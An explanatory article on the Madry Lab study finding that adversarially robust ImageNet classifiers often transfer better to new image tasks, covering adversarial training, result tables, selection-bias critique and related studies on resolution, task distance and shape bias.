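# Transfer learning with adversarially robust ImageNet models: the Madry Lab study and its released models

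## Background: transfer learning, adversarial training and the question the study asked

Transfer learning reuses a model trained on one task, the source, for another task, the target, which usually has less data. It is routine in computer vision, where a project may have only a few thousand labelled images and be unable to train a large network from scratch. The usual source task is classifying the images in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. A network that can do this responds to edges, textures and parts of objects, and much of this also helps in telling one dish, bird or aircraft from another.

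In July 2020, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues reported in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* that image classifiers trained to resist adversarial perturbations (small, deliberate changes to an image that cause errors) often adapt to new tasks better than ordinary classifiers, although they are less accurate on ImageNet itself. The team also released its models. Hadi Salman was then a research engineer at Microsoft Research, where Ashish Kapoor was a research manager. Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom were doctoral students in Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT, the Madry Lab. Salman later took a doctorate under Mądry, and his thesis includes work on transfer learning (MIT CSAIL announcement, *Towards ML Models That We Can Deploy Confidently*).

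Adversarially robust pre-training could help with a new task in two ways. It might raise ordinary accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images, and it might pass on resistance to attack. Salman and colleagues asked whether it raises ordinary accuracy.

### ImageNet pre-training and the two ways of transferring a model

Most of the study's experiments use variants of ResNet, a family of convolutional networks. The 50-layer version, ResNet-50, reduces an image to 2,048 numbers in its next-to-last layer, then applies a linear classifier to them. These numbers are called the image's features, or its representation.

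In fixed-feature transfer, one freezes the pre-trained weights, discards the last layer and trains a new one with an output for each class of the target task. For CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, this leaves about 20,000 weights to learn, against more than 23 million frozen ones. The new layer will do badly if the frozen features do not separate the new classes, so its accuracy is a fairly direct measure of how useful those features are. However, Salman and colleagues did not freeze the running statistics that batch-normalisation layers use to rescale their inputs, so their "fixed" features could shift a little towards the new data.

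Full-network transfer also starts from the pre-trained weights and a new last layer, but then trains all the weights on the target task. It takes more computation and usually works better. Salman and colleagues used the same recipe for both settings, with 150 passes through the target data and a starting learning rate of 0.01 or 0.001, so that the main difference was which weights were updated.

ResNet-50 was a standard choice in 2020 but is now a weak one. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026), an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 averages 68.9% over ten target datasets with few examples per class. MAE-base, a newer network that learned from the same images by filling in hidden patches, averages 77.4%.

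### The received view: more accurate models transfer better

By 2019 the standard reference on choosing a source model was *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018), by Kornblith, Shlens and Le at Google Brain. They transferred 16 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, to 12 image classification datasets of 2,040 to 75,750 training images each. They converted accuracies to log-odds, because a gain of one point means more at 99% than at 50%, and averaged them over the datasets. ImageNet accuracy strongly predicted average transfer accuracy, with a correlation of 0.99 for fixed features and 0.96 when the whole network was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning beat fixed features in 179 of 192 pairings of network and dataset.

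The 0.99 correlation, which seemed to justify picking the network with the best ImageNet score, came from networks that Kornblith and colleagues had retrained themselves under uniform settings. When they used publicly available checkpoints (files of trained weights), the fixed-feature correlation was low and not statistically significant. They traced the low correlation to four training choices, including label smoothing, which softens the target labels, and dropout, which randomly switches off units. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point, but their combined effect on fixed-feature transfer was about as large as the gap between the worst and best of the 16 networks.

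So the study that established the rule also found a large exception to it. Two models with nearly equal ImageNet scores could have features that differed greatly in usefulness, depending on how the models were trained. Fine-tuning removed most of that difference. A later study found another limit to the rule. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) tested models with 57% to 83% ImageNet accuracy on six practical tasks, such as classifying images from camera traps and satellites. On several of these tasks, higher ImageNet accuracy brought no consistent gain.

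### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Microsoft's *Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning*, the team's summary for general readers, gives the example of a photograph of a pig. After a change too small for a person to notice, an ImageNet classifier labels it "airliner" with very high confidence.

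Research on the problem began as work on computer security, and some of it was also motivated by AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended $1.43 million over three years for Mądry's work on robustness to advance AI safety. Ilyas, now a professor at Carnegie Mellon, describes the classifiers' behaviour as "a direct microcosm of the alignment problem" in the Future of Life Institute's profile *Andrew Ilyas*, because their interpretation of the data was valid but did not match the human one.

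The usual defence is to change what the network optimises. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L, a measure of error, small on average over images x and labels y drawn from the data D:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,L(x,y;\theta)\,\big]$$

Adversarial training puts a second optimisation inside the first:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big]$$

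Here δ is a perturbation added to the pixel values, and ‖δ‖₂ is its ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The inner maximum represents an attacker who can choose any δ of length up to ε. The outer minimum represents the trainer, who looks for weights that do well even against that choice. When ε = 0, δ must be zero, so the two formulas are the same. A model trained with the first formula is called a standard model, and one trained with the second is called a robust model.

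This formulation came to the Madry Lab's later work from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who also showed how to solve it well enough in practice. Their method is projected gradient descent, and one step of training in the 2020 study goes as follows. Take a batch of images and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels (in ordinary training one would want it with respect to the weights). This gradient, g, points in the direction in which a small change to the image hurts most. Move the perturbation a distance of 2ε/3 that way. If it is now longer than ε, shrink it back to length ε, an operation written Π:

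$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\varepsilon}\!\left(\delta + \tfrac{2\varepsilon}{3}\cdot\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right)$$

Salman and colleagues did this three times for each batch. With ε = 3, each move has length 2, so two moves can reach the edge of the permitted region and the third can move along it towards a point with higher loss. They then updated the weights as in ordinary training, taking one step to reduce the loss on the perturbed images with their original, correct labels. Each of the three moves needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so training takes roughly four times as much computation as usual.

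The weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights would also change the attacker's best choice. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is suitably convex and the inner search has found the true maximum. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, so the evidence that the method works is experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many different local maxima with very similar loss values, so missing the worst one seemed to matter little. Three moves are still a light search, and Engstrom and colleagues used seven in the 2019 work described below. The ε given for one of these models therefore describes how it was trained and does not guarantee a particular level of resistance.

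### How large a perturbation ε allows

The study's main models use nine values of ε between 0.01 and 5. These values are hard to interpret without the size of the image. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, three per pixel. If each value runs from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads the perturbation evenly, each moves by ε/√150,528, or about ε/388. For ε = 3 that is 0.0077, or about 2 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. For ε = 0.01 it is less than a hundredth of one level.

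An attacker need not spread the change evenly. With ε = 3, an attacker could turn three pixels from black to white and leave the rest alone. With ε = 0.01, an attacker who changed only a single colour value could move it by about two and a half levels. A "robust" model at the bottom of this range has therefore been trained to resist only very small changes.

Salman and colleagues also trained some models with the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the largest change to any single value. With ε = 4/255, every value in the image can change by up to four levels at once. A perturbation that changed every value by four levels would have an ℓ2 length of about 6, so ε values for the two norms are not interchangeable.

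### Why the answer was uncertain in 2020

Robust models are less accurate than standard models on unaltered images. The table shows the percentage of unaltered ImageNet images that Salman and colleagues' networks classify correctly, for each ℓ2 value of ε used in training. WRN-50-2 and WRN-50-4 are versions of ResNet-50 with two and four times the width (the number of channels per layer).

| ε in training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WRN-50-2 | WRN-50-4 |
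|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 69.79 | 75.80 | 76.97 | 77.91 |
| 0.01 | 69.90 | 75.68 | 77.25 | 78.02 |
| 0.1 | 68.77 | 74.78 | 76.74 | 77.64 |
| 0.5 | 65.49 | 73.16 | 75.11 | 76.52 |
| 1 | 62.32 | 70.43 | 73.41 | 75.51 |
| 3 | 53.12 | 62.83 | 66.90 | 69.67 |
| 5 | 45.59 | 56.13 | 60.94 | 65.20 |

The loss in ImageNet accuracy is negligible at the smallest ε. At ε = 3 it is about 13 points for ResNet-50, but only 8 for the widest network. *VanillaBench* (2026) still reports a substantial drop when comparing recent robust models with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a similar architecture. On the received view that more accurate ImageNet models transfer better, a ResNet-50 at 62.83% should transfer worse than all 16 networks that Kornblith and colleagues tested, because it is far less accurate than any of them.

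Mądry's group had itself argued that the penalty might be unavoidable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) used a toy classification problem to show why. One feature of the input agrees with the correct label 95% of the time, while many others are almost pure noise, each only weakly correlated with the label. A classifier that averages the weak features is right more than 99% of the time, but an attacker can reverse the average's correlation with the label by shifting each feature slightly. A classifier that uses only the strong feature resists this attack but is right only 95% of the time. The paper proved that in such a problem any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, however much data it is trained on. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) then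 established that standard image datasets contain such predictive but brittle patterns, which it called non-robust features.

Adversarial training discourages a network from using some patterns that are predictive but brittle. This could hurt transfer if a new task needs those patterns. But they might be of little use outside the source dataset, in which case the network would lose little by ignoring them.

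The main reason for optimism was a set of experiments on what robust features look like. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) took two unrelated photographs and adjusted the pixels of one until its features nearly matched those of the other. With a standard ResNet-50, the adjusted photograph still looked like the original, so unrelated pictures could have nearly identical features. With a robust ResNet-50, the adjusted photograph came to resemble the other one. One can therefore approximately invert robust features to recover a recognisable image, even of kinds of object absent from the training data.

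Engstrom and colleagues also altered images to maximise a single feature. With robust networks, this produced recognisable patterns, such as stripes or red limbs. With standard networks, it produced mostly meaningless texture without regularisation, which adds constraints that steer the result towards natural-looking pictures. They argued that because people do not notice small perturbations, a network that must ignore them is pushed towards features closer to those people use. They therefore called robustness a "prior", a constraint on what a network may learn, with effects well beyond security. The effect on security was also large. Under an attack with ε = 3, the ImageNet accuracy of their standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.13% to 0.13%, while that of their robust one fell from 57.90% to 35.16%.

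None of this work measured transfer. Features that look sensible to a person do not necessarily distinguish 196 models of car, and most of the pictures in the 2019 paper came from networks trained on a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes. The earlier work did give the group a reason to test transfer, and the lab's students had already written MadryLab's *robustness package*, software for training and probing both kinds of model, which the 2020 study used.

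The closest direct evidence, however, came from *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019). Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues retrained the last layer of a robust and a standard ImageNet model on CIFAR images, mainly to see whether resistance to attack would carry over. Salman and colleagues interpreted the results as showing that transferring from the standard model gave better ordinary accuracy.

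## Direct comparisons of robust and standard models

### Design of the study

Salman and colleagues trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50, WRN-50-2 and WRN-50-4 on ImageNet, each in one standard and nine robust versions. They transferred these 40 models to 12 target datasets, most of which Kornblith and colleagues had used, with both fixed-feature and full-network transfer. Some targets, such as the ten-class CIFAR-10, require only broad distinctions. Others are fine-grained, such as Birdsnap, with 500 bird species, and Cars, with 196 car models. DTD contains textures and SUN397 contains scenes. For five of the datasets, they averaged accuracy over classes so that common classes would not dominate the result.

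The main results compare the best standard model with the best robust model for each dataset and kind of transfer. The team searched separately for the best architecture and training settings for each type of model, and included ε in the search for the robust ones. They then ran each best configuration ten more times and averaged the accuracies. They used Welch's t-test, which does not assume that both sets of trials vary equally, to judge whether the difference between the averages was larger than variation between trials would explain.

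### Results on the 12 classification datasets

The table gives the percentage accuracies from the final version of the paper, dated December 2020.

| Target dataset | Fixed features, standard | Fixed features, robust | Full network, standard | Full network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 38.52 | 44.24 | 86.19 | 86.26 |
| Birdsnap | 48.40 | 50.75 | 75.90 | 76.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29 | 95.50 | 97.72 | 98.70 |
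| CIFAR-100 | 60.08 | 81.16 | 86.20 | 89.22 |
| Caltech-101 | 90.01 | 92.54 | 94.85 | 95.67 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.87 | 85.16 | 86.54 | 87.92 |
| Cars | 44.54 | 51.35 | 91.37 | 91.37 |
| DTD | 70.32 | 70.38 | 76.11 | 77.05 |
| Flowers | 91.83 | 92.05 | 97.13 | 96.94 |
| Food | 65.73 | 69.32 | 88.61 | 89.10 |
| Pets | 91.92 | 92.08 | 94.43 | 94.36 |
| SUN397 | 56.02 | 58.80 | 63.90 | 64.97 |

With fixed features, the best robust model beats the standard model on every dataset. Its lead is 21 points on CIFAR-100 and 14 on CIFAR-10, but less than a quarter of a point on DTD, Flowers and Pets. The average lead is 5.2 points, or 2.7 without the two CIFAR datasets, whose small images the team had to enlarge about sevenfold.

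Full-network transfer removes most of the difference between robust and standard models. The average gain from robust models is about 0.75 points, and only CIFAR-100, Caltech-256 and SUN397 gain more than one point. Aircraft, Cars, Flowers and Pets are statistical ties. A small gain can still matter when accuracy is already high. On CIFAR-10, the error rate falls from 2.28% to 1.30%, a cut of more than two fifths. The best robust model never trails the standard model by more than 0.2 points, although robust models as a group have lower ImageNet accuracy.

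The conference version and Microsoft's summary give slightly different figures, which are the highest averages from three trials instead of ten. In four of the 24 comparisons, the model type that scored higher over three trials scored lower over ten. The gaps in those four are all about a third of a point or less, so they are best treated as ties.

### Object detection and segmentation

The team also tested ResNet-50 models in object detection and instance segmentation, using them as backbones, the pre-trained networks on which larger systems are built. An object detection system draws a box around each object and names it, and an instance segmentation system also marks the object's pixels. The team ran the tests on two standard datasets, PASCAL VOC and the larger Microsoft COCO, with the default settings of Detectron2, a widely used detection library.

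The usual score for object detection is average precision (AP). A detector outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence. A box is correct if its class is right and it overlaps the true box enough, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Going down the list from the most confident box traces a curve of precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) against recall (the share of real objects found so far). AP is the area under that curve, averaged over classes and, in COCO's version, over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A perfect score is 100. Mask AP applies the same measure to pixel outlines.

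The conference version of Salman and colleagues gives these results, with standard deviations over four runs for COCO:

| Task | Score | Standard backbone | Best robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC detection | box AP | 52.80 | 53.87 |
| COCO detection | box AP | 39.80 ± 0.08 | 40.07 ± 0.10 |
| COCO instance segmentation | box AP | 40.67 ± 0.06 | 40.91 ± 0.15 |
| COCO instance segmentation | mask AP | 36.92 ± 0.08 | 37.08 ± 0.10 |

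The VOC gain, about one point, is the largest, but it compares the best of twelve robust backbones with a single standard one, and the paper doesn't report the variation between VOC runs. The COCO gains are about a quarter of a point, roughly two to three times the run-to-run standard deviation, so they are probably real, though very small. Earlier figures for COCO detection suggested a gain about twice as large, from 39.61 to 40.13.

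The comparison also depends on the choice of baseline. Detectron2's settings suit its usual backbone, the ResNet-50 from the original ResNet release, which differs slightly from the version the team trained. According to the paper's appendix, the best robust backbone beat that original model on the other tasks but scored 0.07 points lower on COCO detection.

### How fair was the selection?

For each classification comparison, there were 36 robust source models to choose from and four standard ones. Accuracy varies from run to run, so the highest of many scores tends to be too high by chance. If nine models were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top score would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the models' true accuracy.

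Salman and colleagues dealt with this by choosing the models with one set of random seeds and measuring the reported accuracy with another. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the new layer's starting weights and the order of the training images. A model chosen because of a lucky seed has no such advantage in the new runs, so this part of the bias disappears.

New seeds do not remove luck in the source model. The paper gives one ImageNet accuracy for each combination of architecture and ε, which suggests that the team trained each source model once and repeated only the transfer in the ten trials. A source model that happened to learn unusually useful features would keep that advantage in all ten trials. The robust group was more likely to include such a model because it had nine times as many models as the standard group.

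New seeds also do not help if the team chose models by their accuracy on the test images, because a model that happens to suit those images will suit them again. The team probably did this, since the paper lists training and test sets for every target but mentions no validation set, a separate group of labelled images usually reserved for such choices.

Neither problem could plausibly produce a 21-point gain on CIFAR-100, which has 10,000 test images. The problems matter more for the small gains. DTD has only 1,880 test images, so an accuracy of 76% has a sampling error of about one point, roughly the size of the full-network gain on that dataset. Testing both models on the same images makes the error in their difference somewhat smaller. Welch's test doesn't account for this error because it uses only the variation between trials.

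The result depends on the freedom to choose ε. With fixed features, the ResNet-50 trained at ε = 3 beats the standard one by 21 points on CIFAR-100 but loses by 11 points on Birdsnap and 8 on Pets. With full-network transfer, it leads by 2 points on CIFAR-100 and trails by 4 on Pets. The study therefore supports the claim that some robust model usually does at least as well as the best standard one, but not that any robust model can replace a standard one.

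Reviewers raised some of these points in the public NeurIPS reviews of the paper by Salman and colleagues. One asked how to choose ε for a new dataset, and the team had no firm rule to offer. Another called the improvement "marginal" and said the COCO gains were close to the margin of error. The team replied that the gains were consistent, that many exceeded the error bars, and that even modest gains were surprising from models with much worse ImageNet accuracy. A third reviewer warned that COCO scores can vary by about 0.3 AP between runs and asked whether the results were averages. The conference version reports averages over four runs. The meta-review still called the paper "a clear accept".

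### How much depends on the widest network

Salman and colleagues' appendix lists the accuracy of every architecture at every ε. Its best entries match the older three-trial figures, so small differences deserve little weight. But WRN-50-4's fixed-feature accuracy on CIFAR-100 rises by 15 points between ε = 0 and ε = 0.01, while the accuracy of the other three networks barely changes.

| Network | CIFAR-100, ε = 0 | CIFAR-100, ε = 0.01 | Average change over all 12 datasets |
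|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 54.58 | 53.92 | −0.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 57.94 | 60.06 | +0.8 |
| WRN-50-2 | 60.14 | 59.52 | −1.0 |
| WRN-50-4 | 57.68 | 72.88 | +4.7 |

Training at ε = 0.01 requires almost no robustness, yet it improves WRN-50-4's transfer accuracy on 11 of the 12 datasets and hardly changes its ImageNet accuracy. WRN-50-2, which is half as wide, gets worse on 11 of the 12. WRN-50-4 also improves in full-network transfer, where its CIFAR-100 accuracy rises from 85.99% to 88.70%, while ResNet-50's rises only from 85.02% to 85.20%.

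This affects the main results because, in fixed-feature transfer, WRN-50-4 has the best score among robust models on all 12 datasets but the best score among standard models on only two. The next table shows the fixed-feature gains recalculated from the appendix, first with all four architectures and then without WRN-50-4.

| Target dataset | Gain with all four networks | Gain without WRN-50-4 |
|---|---|---|
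| CIFAR-100 | +20.9 | +20.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | +14.2 | +13.9 |
| Cars | +6.0 | +2.7 |
| Aircraft | +5.5 | +3.1 |
| Food | +3.5 | +0.2 |
| SUN397 | +2.8 | −0.8 |
| Caltech-101 | +2.6 | +1.7 |
| Birdsnap | +2.4 | +0.8 |
| Caltech-256 | +2.3 | +0.6 |
| DTD | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Pets | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Flowers | −0.1 | −0.6 |

The CIFAR gains barely change. On the other ten datasets, the average gain falls from 2.6 points to 0.8, which still includes some selection bias because these figures come from the same runs used to select the best models. Similarly, for ResNet-50 alone, no value of ε improves fixed-feature accuracy by as much as half a point on Food, Pets or SUN397.

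The cause of the jump is unknown. Salman and colleagues interpret their results as showing that robust models keep improving as they widen, while standard models level off or get worse. That would fit the table if even a trace of adversarial training restored the benefit of width. The single standard WRN-50-4 may instead have unusually poor features for some reason unrelated to robustness. Its normal ImageNet score does not rule this out, because Kornblith and colleagues had found that minor training choices could greatly alter fixed-feature transfer while barely changing ImageNet accuracy. Training several standard WRN-50-4 models with different seeds would help distinguish the two explanations.

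### A concurrent study with small target datasets

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues at Berkeley reached a similar conclusion at almost the same time in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020). They compared one standard ResNet-50 with three robust ones, one trained with ε = 3 in the ℓ2 norm and two with ε = 4/255 and 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. They retrained the last layer together with zero, one, three or nine of the preceding blocks of layers, a compromise between fixed-feature and full-network transfer. They also varied the amount of target data from 100 images to the full training set. They counted 14,400 fine-tuned models across six target datasets, with an average of 15 seeds.

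All six target datasets contain small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and MNIST (handwritten digits). The table shows how many points the ℓ2 robust model scored above the standard one when the group retrained three blocks.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
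| 100 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +14.4 | +5.7 | +17.5 | +15.1 |
| 400 | +4.8 | +3.2 | +24.7 | +3.3 | +19.2 | +6.2 |
| 1,600 | +4.0 | +7.8 | +15.7 | +2.2 | +10.9 | +2.7 |
| 6,400 | +3.6 | +3.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 | +6.9 | +1.4 |
| 25,600 | +1.0 | +0.6 | +2.1 | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| All | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

The robust model's gains over the standard one are largest when target data is scarce, though not always with the smallest samples. With 100 CIFAR-100 images, one per class, both models score below 9%. With 400 SVHN images, the robust model scores 62% and the standard one 37%. With the full training sets, every gain is below one percentage point, and each of those figures comes from a single run. Transfer no longer helped on the full SVHN, KMNIST and MNIST training sets, where a network trained from scratch beat all four pre-trained ones.

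This study adds evidence on data scarcity, because Salman and colleagues did not vary the amount of data within a dataset. It does not test whether the result extends to larger photographs, where the case for robust models is weakest. It is also not a fully independent replication, because Utrera and colleagues took all four source models from the Madry Lab's robustness package, though the checkpoints differ from those in the 2020 study. They did adversarially train one model themselves, using a single attack step, and it transferred almost as well.

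### A conflicting result

The earlier study *Adversarially robust transfer learning* found the opposite for ordinary accuracy. When only the last layer of a ResNet-50 was retrained, the standard model reached 90.49% on CIFAR-10 and 72.84% on CIFAR-100, while the robust model reached 88.33% and 68.88%. The group trained the robust model with an ℓ∞ limit of 5/255, using a form of adversarial training that needs less computation.

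Utrera and colleagues suggested that the type of constraint explained the conflict, since their best model used the ℓ2 norm. But the norm alone cannot explain it, because their ℓ∞ model with ε = 4/255 beat the standard model in 58 of 60 combinations of dataset and training-set size. Too strong a constraint may be part of the explanation, since the model with ε = 8/255 lost on CIFAR-100 when target data was plentiful, scoring 76.06% against the standard model's 78.49% with all 50,000 images.

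Salman and colleagues also tested ℓ∞ models on the two CIFAR datasets, and every one of them beat the standard model. With fixed features and a perturbation limit of 4/255, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 78.16% to 93.35% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.57% to 77.17% on CIFAR-100. With full-network transfer, the gains were about one point on CIFAR-10 and two on CIFAR-100. The limits they tested lie on both sides of 5/255, so perturbation size does not explain the difference between the two fixed-feature studies either.

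The two studies' results differ more for the standard models. The same architecture, with only its last layer retrained, scored about 90% on CIFAR-10 in the 2019 study and under 80% in the 2020 one. On CIFAR-100, the score was about 15 points higher in 2019. Differences in how the two groups prepared the images or trained the last layer could explain these gaps, but neither paper compares the procedures. Measured against the 2019 standard scores, the 2020 study's best robust ResNet-50 is still ahead, but by about 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CIFAR-100, instead of 15 and 21. Because the studies used different training procedures, this comparison gives only a rough estimate of how much of the largest reported gains may depend on a weak baseline.

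## Experiments and theories on why robust models transfer differently

### Accuracy and robustness as separate influences

Salman and colleagues proposed that ImageNet accuracy and robustness each improve transfer when the other is held fixed. This would explain why some robust models transfer better despite their lower ImageNet accuracy. Raising ε increases robustness but lowers accuracy, so its net effect on transfer would depend on the target dataset.

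To hold robustness fixed, the researchers trained six other architectures, from the large DenseNet-161 to the small MNASNet, once with ε = 0 (standard) and once with ε = 3 (robust). They then fine-tuned all the weights on seven datasets. The table gives R², the share of the variation in transfer accuracy that a linear fit on ImageNet accuracy explains. The last column counts the architectures whose robust version transferred better than the standard one.

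| Target dataset | R², standard | R², ε = 3 | Robust version better (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 6 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Caltech-256 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Cars | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Flowers | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Pets | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0 |

More accurate robust models tend to transfer better, as the hypothesis predicts. The main text of the paper gives only the CIFAR-10 figures, where the fit is much closer for robust models than for standard ones. Robust models have the closer fit on only three of the seven datasets, and with six networks per fit, one outlier, such as the robust MNASNet's 26.98% on Flowers, can change R² a lot. The last column also shows that ε = 3 can lower accuracy. On Pets, the best robust network reaches 91.85% and the best standard one 94.55%.

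The claim about fixed accuracy is harder to test because adversarial training lowers accuracy, so a robust model can match a standard one only if it has some other advantage, such as size. The robust DenseNet-161 and the standard MobileNet-v2 have similar ImageNet accuracies (66.12% and 65.26%), and the robust network transfers better to six of the seven datasets, but it is also much larger. The robust WRN-50-4 (ε = 3) almost exactly matches the standard ResNet-18 on ImageNet (69.67% and 69.79%). With fixed features, it transfers better to only seven of 12 datasets, despite being far larger, and does worse on Birdsnap, Cars, DTD, Flowers and Pets.

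ImageNet accuracy may also explain why robust models keep transferring better as they get wider. At ε = 3, fixed-feature accuracy on CIFAR-100 rises from 79.43% for ResNet-50 to 80.61% at twice the width and 81.08% at four times. Quadrupling the width also adds 6.8 points of ImageNet accuracy at ε = 3, but only 2.1 at ε = 0. The standard models' drop at the greatest width depends on a single model, the WRN-50-4, whose features may be unusually poor.

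### Image resolution and fine detail

The best ε varies widely between datasets. With fixed features, WRN-50-4 does best at ε = 3 on both CIFAR datasets and at 0.25 or less on the other ten. Salman and colleagues suggested that the best value depends on how fine the distinctions between classes are, and illustrated this with an artificial dataset of two classes. Images in one class are entirely black, and images in the other are black except for one pixel of brightness δ, so the ℓ2 distance between the classes is δ. A standard network could separate the classes however small δ is, but a network that has learned to ignore all changes of length up to ε cannot if δ is less than ε, which means finer distinctions need a smaller ε.

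Enlarging images makes the differences between them longer in this sense. If each pixel of a 32 × 32 image becomes a 7 × 7 block, a difference of δ in one pixel becomes a difference of δ in 49 pixels, with length √49 × δ = 7δ. A network that doesn't respond to changes of up to length 3 in the enlarged image would miss only differences shorter than about 0.43 in the original. This may be why models trained with a large ε can still transfer well to CIFAR. The example is idealised, since the features of a real robust network still respond a little to small changes, and a new last layer can amplify that response.

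Salman and colleagues tested the idea by shrinking the images in all 12 datasets to 32 × 32 pixels, scaling them back up and repeating the transfer experiments. The table gives fixed-feature accuracies for ResNet-50.

| Target dataset | Original, ε = 0 | Original, ε = 3 | Shrunken, ε = 0 | Shrunken, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 37.27 | 39.32 | 15.87 | 28.59 |
| Birdsnap | 48.35 | 37.10 | 13.85 | 22.98 |
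| CIFAR-10 | 79.61 | 94.77 | 79.63 | 94.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.94 | 79.43 | 58.01 | 79.50 |
| Caltech-101 | 88.95 | 87.43 | 56.55 | 78.86 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.21 | 75.42 | 42.73 | 59.79 |
| Cars | 44.52 | 40.34 | 13.16 | 24.19 |
| DTD | 68.14 | 59.59 | 41.28 | 43.83 |
| Flowers | 91.28 | 86.49 | 66.65 | 78.31 |
| Food | 65.49 | 58.90 | 36.46 | 46.45 |
| Pets | 90.92 | 82.54 | 53.98 | 69.43 |
| SUN397 | 54.69 | 49.30 | 23.62 | 33.90 |

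The robust model does worse than the standard model on nine of the 12 datasets with the original images, but better on all 12 when the images are shrunk. With the shrunken images, the best ε for ResNet-50 is always between 1 and 5. This comparison is the clearest evidence about when robust features help, because the photographs and classes stay the same and only the level of detail changes.

The test on shrunken images doesn't settle why robust models transfer differently. Both models get worse when the detail disappears, but on Caltech-256 the standard model loses 39 points and the robust one 16. The standard model may depend on the missing detail, as the one-pixel example suggests. It may also do badly because blurred pictures look unlike anything in its training data. Salman and colleagues called resolution a crude proxy for how fine the distinctions are and did not regard the test as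 conclusive. Fine-tuning the whole network removes most of the difference between the models. On shrunken images, the robust ResNet-50 with ε = 3 then does better than the standard one on eight datasets, by at most 3.7 points, and slightly worse on four.

In *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020) proposed that whether robust models transfer better depends on how far the new task is from the old one. They retrained the last layer, and the batch normalisation before it, of a standard and a robust (ε = 3) ImageNet ResNet-50. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the robust model scored 76.90% and the standard one 50.46%. On Stanford Dogs, whose pictures come from ImageNet, the robust model scored 66.25% and the standard one 88.39%. The robust model also scored lower on birds, cars, flowers and indoor scenes.

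These results alone cannot separate the effect of distance from that of resolution, because the datasets on which the robust model scored higher contain tiny images. But Terzi and colleagues also ran tests with CIFAR-100 as the source, where the source and target images are all about the same size. The robust model scored lower on the similar CIFAR-10, 74.47% to 80.18%, but 15 points higher on both digit datasets, SVHN and MNIST. Distance from the source therefore seems to matter even when resolution does not vary, although telling digits apart may also require less fine detail. Here too, training the full network reduced every gap to less than a point.

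### Shapes, textures and influential images

Another explanation is that robust models rely more on shapes and less on textures. Utrera and colleagues tested this on Stylized ImageNet, whose pictures keep the shapes of ImageNet objects but have the textures of paintings. Without further training, their robust ResNet-50 classified 20.1% of these pictures correctly and the standard one 11.4%. After fine-tuning on stylised pictures, the scores were 64.2% and 36.1%.

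They also altered Caltech-101 in two ways that damage texture. When they reduced the images to 32 × 32, the robust model scored 83.7% and the standard one 79.1%. When they removed the highest spatial frequencies, which carry the sharpest detail, the robust model scored 85.3% and the standard one 80.7%. On unaltered Caltech-101 images, in Salman and colleagues' fixed-feature tests, the standard ResNet-50 scored 1.5 points higher than the robust one with ε = 3. The two groups retrained different numbers of layers, so the comparison is loose, but it agrees with the resolution test.

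A preference for shape is probably not enough to explain better transfer. Salman and colleagues transferred a model trained on Stylized ImageNet, where it could not rely on the usual textures, and it did worse than the robust models on every dataset they tried. A preference for shape also doesn't make a model robust. Under a weak attack with ε = 3/16, Utrera and colleagues' ordinary ImageNet model was right 34.7% of the time, while a model trained only on stylised images was right 25.5% of the time.

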